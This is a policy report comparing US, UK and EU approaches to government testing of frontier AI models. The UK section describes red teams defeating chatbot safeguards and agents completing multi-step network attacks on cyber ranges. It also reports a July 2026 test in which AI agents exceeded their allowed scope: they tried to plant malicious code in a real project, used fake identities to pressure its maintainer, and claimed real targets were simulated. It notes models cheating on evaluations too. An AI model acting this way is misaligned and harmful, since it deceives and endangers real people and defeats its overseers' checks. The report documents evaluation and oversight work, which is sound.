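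The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), which criticises a later bill containing the same programme, also objects that the department may not be able to protect the weights. The foundation, a technology policy group, counts 159 successful intrusions at the department between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence reached the department's business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a Kansas City plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons. The bill does not require the department to keep the weights on a classified system, which would be better protected than a business network.

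The foundation calls voluntary testing a "healthy equilibrium" and would leave testing with CAISI, which already has agreements with the leading developers. It published this argument in April 2026, before the government stopped CAISI's reports and restricted two of Anthropic's models. Those actions make the voluntary system look less stable.

### Promoting AI and testing it

The department also wants AI to succeed. *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023) reported that in August 2023 the department's laboratories were preparing to ask Congress for an AI programme that might cost billions of dollars. In November 2025, two months after Hawley introduced his bill, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which combines the department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models to speed up research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to work with the department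 on the mission. Under the bill, the department would test the models of companies it relies on as partners.

Congress has dealt with a similar conflict before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers. By the early 1970s, critics thought the commission was too lenient with the industry. Some scientists at its own laboratories doubted that emergency cooling systems would work in a serious reactor accident, and critics accused it of playing down those doubts.

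In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and divided its work. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety. Research, development and weapons went to another agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977. Hawley and Blumenthal would therefore give AI testing to the department that inherited the work Congress had separated from regulation.

The comparison with the Atomic Energy Commission is inexact. The commission could refuse a licence, but the Energy Department would have no clear power to reject a model. Any bias would matter more when the department chose tests, decided how much material to request, and advised Congress on permanent rules. Its motive for bias would also be different. The commission was trying to build a new industry, whereas AI companies can grow without the Energy Department. The department needs their models for its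 own research, and a harsh report could make a company a less willing partner.

Supporters of the bill could reply that separate offices would limit the conflict. The testing programme could have its own staff and budget, and its head could report directly to the Energy Secretary instead of to the officials who run the Genesis Mission. Blind evaluations would make it harder to favour a partner. The Atomic Energy Commission tried part of this solution in 1961, when it put its regulatory staff under a director who reported directly to the commissioners. But the commissioners remained responsible for both promotion and safety, and Congress separated the two completely in 1974. The Energy Secretary would likewise be responsible for both the Genesis Mission and the testing programme.

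A separate agency can also lose its independence. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* describes executive orders from 2025 that gave the White House budget office oversight of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulatory process and required faster licensing. The orders also called for the commission to consult the Defense and Energy departments on radiation exposure limits, so the Energy Department has regained some influence over nuclear safety.

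### The bill's prospects and its rivals

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no further action as of June 2026. In September the two sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote, but House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against burdensome rules and Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. The bill does not appear to have advanced by early December. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

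The sponsors could reintroduce the bill. Democrats will then control both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but Trump could still veto the bill. Hawley has also turned to a different approach, proposing in late September to make companies liable for harm from recklessly designed AI agents (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

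The closest successor is the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released in March 2026. It includes the Energy Department programme with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Fox Rothschild's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026). The draft would also write CAISI into law, leaving the government with two offices testing the same models.

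Most of the rival proposals give the main role to the Commerce Department or the NSA. Under the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a new Commerce official would license independent organisations to assess developers. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). By December Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, a Republican.

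In the Senate, Republican leaders and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have discussed letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. One of the negotiators, Ted Cruz, chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, answers some of the questions that Hawley and Blumenthal left open. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead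 with deployment, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This protects companies from endless delay, but a dangerous model might be released because the agency had too few testers to finish its review in time.

The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* would use the Energy Department's laboratories without requiring developers to submit models. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced it in May 2025 with four colleagues from both parties. NIST would lead a pilot programme of testbeds, facilities for rigorous and repeatable tests, to develop ways of measuring the AI systems that federal agencies use. The Commerce and Energy departments would have 180 days to sign a memorandum giving NIST access to the Energy Department's staff and facilities. A working group of up to ten members from government, industry and universities would then write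 a strategy, which the Commerce Department would have to publish. NIST would have two years from enactment to develop the testbeds with the Energy Department.

An earlier version of the bill passed the Senate Commerce Committee but never reached a floor vote (CDO Magazine, 2025). The new version was still in committee in June 2026. It would not give the government access to unreleased models, but its division of labour could also work in a compulsory scheme. NIST could design the tests, the laboratories could run the classified ones, and an agency with no stake in the Genesis Mission could decide whether a developer had complied.

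## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

Under the TEST AI Act, one American agency would design tests and another would lend it laboratories and staff. The United Kingdom gives more of this work to a single body, its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which employs its own AI researchers and brings in specialists in weapons, public health and codebreaking to work with them. The institute publishes many of its results. It has no legal right to test a model and no power to stop a release.

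### A research team inside a ministry

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. In a May 2024 article for the institute, Hogarth recalled that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and by the time of his article it had more than 30 technical researchers.

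Ministers wanted a research body rather than an inspectorate. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, governments needed to understand AI better to develop effective policy on it. Because AISI has its own researchers, it depends less on other agencies than CAISI does. The same team can write a test, build the software to run it, and repeat the test on each new model. In April 2024 AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

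*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express, says the institute has roughly 100 staff, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding. That funding must cover several years, because American comparisons of the institute with CAISI imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. At that rate, the money would last five to six years.

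AISI competes for staff with AI companies, which can generally pay more than a government. It can offer recruits early access to the companies' models and some influence over how the companies fix them. Xander Davies, an American computer scientist who leads one of its red teams, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

In late October 2026, AISI's website still listed the institute as part of the science ministry, although the government was reorganising its departments. By November, a parliamentary committee was overseeing a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

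AISI's closest partner on cyberattacks is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI measures what models can do, and the NCSC turns the results into advice for businesses. The two have also published joint work on how defenders can use AI and on how researchers should report weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Other AISI teams study fraud, cybercrime and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

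### Access by agreement

No British law requires a developer to give AISI a model, so the institute relies on voluntary agreements with companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. In its first year, AISI focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models then available. It argued that government testers could use national security knowledge that other independent evaluators lack.

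AISI's experts also help developers with their safeguards. In one demonstration, a chatbot refused to give AISI's red team instructions for making anthrax, but complied after the team used a program to send it thousands of prompts. Davies's team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. The institute gives such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

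AISI has become more willing to name the models it tests. Its first two detailed reports on named models, in late 2024, covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it tested jointly with CAISI. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* contrasts them with results on 22 anonymised models. Testers found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts to break those models' safeguards, about one for every 29 attempts. Every model was vulnerable, because a safeguard that usually holds can still fail against an automated attack.

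By December 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. In 2026 it published results for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. The Astra report shows that AISI can publish unfavourable findings about a company whose cooperation it needs. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

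AISI does not publish all of its findings. The New York Times agreed to withhold the name of the chatbot in the anthrax demonstration for safety reasons. Outsiders cannot tell how many other findings AISI has given only to companies or security agencies, or whether companies' objections affected what it published.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's work on cyberattacks shows how a standing research team can develop its tests over time. The institute began in 2023 by asking chatbots questions about hacking. It then used capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden string of characters. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed them in 73% of attempts.

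A capture-the-flag task tests one skill, whereas a real intruder must combine many. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one called The Last Ones, in which the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a company's network. The agent starts by surveying the network, then has to exploit flaws, steal credentials such as passwords, move between machines, and analyse unfamiliar software to reach the database.

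The attack has 32 steps, which the testers group into nine milestones to give credit for partial progress. The agent uses standard hacking tools and can process up to 100 million tokens. When its record of the work grows too long, software condenses the earlier parts so that the agent can continue.

AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for the whole attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

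The following month AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos checkpoint was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

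A small improvement at each step can greatly increase how often a model completes a long attack. Suppose each of the 32 steps has the same chance p of success and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then p³². A model that finishes 30% of its attempts needs a p of about 96.3%, and one that finishes 60% needs about 98.4%, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step doubles the completion rate. In practice some steps are harder than others. If all the steps were equally hard, the April version would have averaged about 18 completed steps rather than 22, so it probably failed more often at the later, harder steps.

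Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and about 26% to 88% for six in ten. The results on The Last Ones alone therefore do not establish that the later checkpoint was better. Its success on Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never completed, is some further evidence that it was.

The amount of computation also affects the result. Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have done better with more. An attacker with a larger budget might succeed more often than the model did in AISI's tests.

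AISI uses its shorter tasks to estimate how quickly models are improving. It calculates the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that a model completes 80% of the time when limited to 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But the estimates for long tasks depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every try, so the test could no longer measure the upper limit of its ability.

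The ranges soon had the same problem, since by December 2026 two OpenAI models were breaking into the hardest one in every completed run.

### What the range leaves out

The agent on The Last Ones starts with a foothold in the network, so the test does not measure whether it could have got in from outside, perhaps by tricking an employee or finding a flaw in a public website. The network is also small, has no staff watching for intruders, and lacks many of the defensive tools that a large company would use.

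The scoring does not penalise noise either. On a real network, an agent that tries hundreds of passwords may set off an alarm within minutes and lose its access, but on the range it can continue. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time, but the first failure might lead a real company to repair the flaw, which would make the other four attempts much harder.

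AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access. It did not claim that the model could defeat a well-defended network. The results also do not show that a bank would be safe, because nobody had tested the model against defences like a bank's.

Failure on a range can also be misleading. The first version of Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, a range meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck on ordinary office computers before reaching the equipment, so the test did not measure how well it could attack the equipment itself.

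A model may also succeed by taking a shortcut that the evaluation's designers did not intend. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A single attempt can use 100 million tokens, which makes its record slow to check, so AISI has released software to help evaluators search and interpret these records.

AISI plans to add software that detects intrusions on individual machines, active monitoring, and responses to attacks in progress. A range with these defences would better answer the bank's question, but it would be harder to standardise because the result would depend on the quality of the simulated defenders. AISI also plans to track how AI-assisted searches for weaknesses perform on real systems.

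### The runs of July 2026

Testing can itself endanger outsiders. In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block requests for help with hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

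In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Some agents also left messages and accounts that agents in later runs found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that human caution had stopped several attempts that came close to succeeding.

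Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These figures do not measure how often either model would misbehave in ordinary use. The filters were off, and the runs were not independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

AISI had deliberately connected the test environment to the internet, so the agents did not break out of it. The institute had accepted the risk of doing this with weaker models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected traffic through an anonymity network. Staff ended all the runs within an hour.

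Mistakes in the test contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In several runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding the permitted scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed. AISI had not specifically told them not to deceive people online, because it had assumed the models' training made such an instruction unnecessary.

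AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had made the changes it had promised and could resume most of its work. It now restricts internet access more tightly, monitors agents as they work so it can block actions outside the task, and checks more carefully that the intended solution is possible. The NCSC helped with the changes. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had also scanned about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour.

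The institute also investigated why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

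Anthropic ran its own analysis by restarting the original run partway through. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of those replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. The run had already gone wrong by the point where the replays started, so 83% is not the chance that the model would attack in a fresh test. However, the other models' lower rates suggest that the circumstances alone were not responsible.

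These investigations make it harder to dismiss the behaviour as role-play in a fictional exercise. An agent that justifies its actions by claiming that real people are simulated is dangerous whether or not it believes the claim. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm even when a model behaves unexpectedly.

AISI published an account of its mistakes within weeks, along with a technical report, and said it would work with METR on an independent review. An outside review is particularly useful because AISI was investigating a test that it had designed and failed to supervise closely enough.

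### Dependence on companies and on Washington

Anthropic gave AISI access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, making it the only government body outside the United States to test the model. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. By September its position looked less secure. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI disclosed in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

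On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes this as a resumption after the Trump administration blocked access. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, and AISI did publish its results on GPT-6 Astra in September. In The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan expresses confidence in Britain's relationship with the United States but concedes that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

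The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) treats this dependence as a serious weakness. The committee, whose members come from three parties, points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor disclosure of incidents. It lists the lack of a legal power to obtain models among ten gaps in British AI safety.

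A law requiring developers to give AISI access before they sell a model in Britain would solve only part of the problem. Many developers would probably comply to keep their British customers, but most of the leading ones have their headquarters in the United States or China. If the American government forbade a company to share a model, the law could keep the model off the British market but could not easily get AISI access to it. To secure that access, Britain would also need an agreement with the American government.

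### A narrower remit

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It said AISI would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. The founding paper had included both safety and security in the institute's scope, and the institute had planned to study how AI affects individuals and society.

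The objection is that a model can do widespread harm without helping anyone make a weapon. A system that treats some job applicants unfairly, for example, might never come to a security institute's attention. The government answers that a specialised body should spend its limited time on the most serious dangers.

AISI's work has remained broader than its name. Since it was renamed, the institute has studied whether chatbots mislead voters, how AI persuades people, whether it flatters users, and how much it raises productivity at work. It also tests whether models would sabotage safety research, and supports research on keeping AI systems under human control. By February 2026, its fund for research on human control, together with partners, had committed £27 million. None of its blog titles concerns discrimination, but that was also true before 2025, so the new name probably changed how the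 institute describes itself more than it changed its published research.

### No power to act on a finding

If AISI finds a dangerous ability in a model, it can tell the developer, warn other parts of government or publish the result, but it cannot delay the model's release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents show that companies have responded to some of its findings. However, a company is more likely to fix a weakness in its filters than to withhold a profitable product because AISI considers the remaining risk too high.

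Keeping the institute out of enforcement helps developers stay open with it, and a House of Commons select committee would preserve that separation. The committee proposes an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator, with AISI continuing to supply technical evidence. The regulator could pause risky training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

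This would leave AISI with the work it already does well and give a separate regulator the authority to act on the results. Companies would not see the two bodies as completely separate, because a frank conversation with AISI could still lead to action by the regulator. The two bodies would need clear rules on which findings they share.

The government has promised less. It plans to amend a cybersecurity bill to deal with AI incidents and near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), announced with AISI and the NCSC, presents other protective measures. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Narayan says that ministers will "legislate wherever necessary" and urges companies not to release systems whose risks they cannot control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects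 that the plans give regulators no new powers, set no timetable and place no obligations on developers. Even the proposed incident reports might come only from operators of essential services that an AI system had harmed, not from the company that built it.

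## The European Union's AI Office and its hired experts

The European Union's AI Office can test a model without the developer's consent and act on what it finds, powers that Britain's institute lacks. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the office can demand access to a model on the European market, require changes and impose fines. But it has no weapons laboratories or codebreakers of its own, so it gets much of its expertise from outside.

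The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and is not a separate legal body. A developer that talks frankly to the Office's scientists is therefore talking to the institution that may later fine it.

### The powers that took effect in August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. For models released before the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

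Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that providers of these models must address, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act covers models with systemic risk even if they have an open licence, whereas the NSA's review excludes open-weight models.

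Four articles contain the main powers.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states |
| 93 | Require compliance or safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | New safeguards require a serious, well-supported concern from an evaluation |
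| 101 | Fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The provider must have a chance to respond |

The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, about 11 days' revenue. The Commission has imposed larger fines on American technology companies under other laws. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million for breaching the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

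### From a suspicion to a corrective measure

If a model on sale in Europe seemed to help beginners grow a dangerous virus, the case could go through six steps.

1. Someone alerts the Office. The Act's scientific panel can issue a formal warning called a qualified alert, a company that builds products on the model can complain, or an employee can use the Office's whistleblower tool.
2. The Office requests the developer's own test results. It may also begin a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal tests and safeguards.
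3. After consulting the AI Board, the Office decides to evaluate the model, and the Commission sets a deadline for access.
4. The Office's staff or outside experts run the tests.
5. If the results support the concern, the Commission can require better safeguards or have the model taken off the market.
6. If the developer refuses access, gives misleading answers or ignores the required measures, the Commission can start proceedings for a fine. The developer then gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing.

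The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate whether a provider has complied with the law only if the information already gathered is insufficient. An evaluation to investigate a systemic risk has no such condition, so the Office could go almost directly from a qualified alert to a test.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the European Commission request the source code, the weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, so testers should be able to examine a model without its usual filters. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the test, which helps keep the questions secret. Testers must trust the developer to do this unless they run the model on their own computers.

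In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only prima facie evidence (evidence that is convincing at first sight) that the developer has broken the law. A developer might challenge this power in court because the Commission set it out in its own implementing regulation, and the parts of the Act it cites as authority concern how to conduct evaluations and fining proceedings.

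### Why the security agencies are largely absent

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 2(3) of the AI Act accordingly does not affect member states' powers over national security, and it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers a public chatbot from a company that also supplies excluded systems.

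The Commission has no equivalent of the NSA or GCHQ to call on. France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, but the Commission cannot order French weapons scientists to grade a model's answers. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a member state can also refuse to supply information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

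A national agency could choose to help. But it would have to trust the Commission with sensitive findings, and might not want 26 other governments to learn what it knows about foreign hackers or weapons.

The EU's own technical bodies can fill only part of this gap. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps governments and companies defend their networks but does not spy on foreign hackers. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has nuclear laboratories that work on safety and safeguards rather than weapon design.

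### The scientific panel and the contractors

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts for two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The members advise on test methods and on which models count as having systemic risk. They must be independent of AI providers, and the Commission can appoint them directly to evaluate a model.

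The Commission put out a tender worth €9.08 million for regular testing work, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The Commission divided the work into six contracts, or lots. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the value of the first four, which leaves €2.28 million for the other two.

| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
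| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI | Part of €2.28 million |
| 6 | Software and cloud support for testing agents | Part of €2.28 million |

Contractors on the first five lots hold workshops with the Office to work out how each kind of harm could happen and what test result should cause concern. According to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, they also adapt public benchmarks and write new tests that are "private to the Commission". The Office can ask them for red teaming and uplift studies.

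FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won Lot 1. According to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. FAR.AI also does red teaming for Lot 4 as a subcontractor. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won the work on sociotechnical risks, which runs until the end of 2028, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026).

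SecureBio is contributing its Virology Capabilities Test to the AI Office's work, writing new tests for threats that existing ones miss, and comparing models' scores with those of human experts (SecureBio, 2026). It had previously won a contract from CAISI for similar work, so the Office can benefit from experience gained in the United States without access to that government's secrets. But if the EU and the United States rely on the same specialists, both could fail to test for a threat that those specialists overlook.

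The contracts are small. They total €9.08 million over three years, or about €3 million a year, which is roughly 4% of the British institute's estimated annual budget. Lot 1 provides about €600,000 a year to cover four kinds of weapon, and a single uplift study with many volunteers could use up much of that.

Independence is also hard to guarantee in such a small field. Before appointing an outside expert to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. A ban would exclude many people who learned to test frontier models by working for the companies that make them, but a lenient approach would give a developer's rivals and critics reason to distrust the result. The developer may also object to an appointment, but must give reasons.

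The Office is also building its own testing capacity. It ran the cyber tests of AI agents with two other bodies in an international exercise in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It added 38 staff in the summer of 2026, the Associated Press reported, and has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. By September the Commission was working on secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself. The Commission also plans to fund a separate EU evaluation capacity under its July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI.

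### The first four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so he may have seen the requests.

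According to Mondaq, the requests went out in two sets of letters. The larger set, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. The other went to an undisclosed number of developers and asked about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. News reports often described the requests instead as a safety review of more than 30 companies. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

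The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but the Act allows the Commission to fine a model provider that fails to comply with a request under Article 91.

The July hacking incidents gave the Office a more urgent matter to examine. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. By late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

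In an open letter to EU leaders, three European non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, called for the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They also warned that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, including how much computation they used. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92, a corrective measure or a fine against a model provider.

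### Access before release

The Commission also does not appear to have confirmed that it tested any of the year's leading models before release. Before the enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. Officials had not yet decided whether the AI Office, ENISA or another department would use it. They had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without obtaining access. The British institute had already tested that model by agreement. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* presented this as evidence that European regulators still depended on companies' goodwill.

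That conclusion was fair at the time, but it came before the Commission could compel access. Even now, the Commission's power over unreleased models is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the Office must wait for the release. The Commission could reply that providers have to assess risks throughout a model's life, and that its power to keep a model off the market would mean little if it could not examine the model before release.

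Geography is another limit. A company that offers a powerful hacking model only to selected American customers may not have placed it on the EU market, but someone who stole it could still attack a European hospital. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers, which would let officials see new models much earlier. Most of those developers are American, so the plan would probably need their consent and perhaps the US government's.

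### Legal power and secret knowledge

The AI Office's lack of classified information matters most when testing models on nuclear weapons and, to a lesser extent, on cyberattacks by foreign intelligence services. Its contractors can test models on biology, manipulation or loss of control using largely public knowledge.

For most of these risks, a regulator with legal power can get the expertise it lacks more easily than a testing agency can get legal power, because that takes a new law. The Office can hire specialists, and it can question a developer about a weakness that the British institute has published.

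Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that developers still make important decisions themselves, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public classification of these choices that would make developers disclose them without dictating what they choose. If a company stopped after ten failed attempts to make its model write a working exploit, for example, the Office could ask why it had not tried a hundred. The Office would need enough expertise to recognise a poor answer.

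Secret evidence would also be difficult to use in a European case. If French weapons scientists found that a model had produced a workable weapon design, they might tell the Commission only that the risk was serious. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the developer is entitled to answer the findings against it and normally to see the documents those findings mention, with confidential parts removed. The Commission would have to show that the danger was real without revealing which part of the design was correct.

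## The National Security Agency's evaluations of commercial computers

Beginning in the 1980s, NSA staff tested commercial computers against a standard the agency had published. Private laboratories took over the work in the late 1990s. The European Union today could not use an intelligence agency to test commercial technology in this way. Among older testing programmes, this one most resembles the NSA's present role in AI.

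The fullest account is Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Lipner worked on computer security for the Air Force in the early 1970s, reviewed the NSA's standard before its publication, and later retired from Microsoft. He therefore knew both the evaluators and the companies, but he was not a neutral observer of either.

### From building secure computers to grading them

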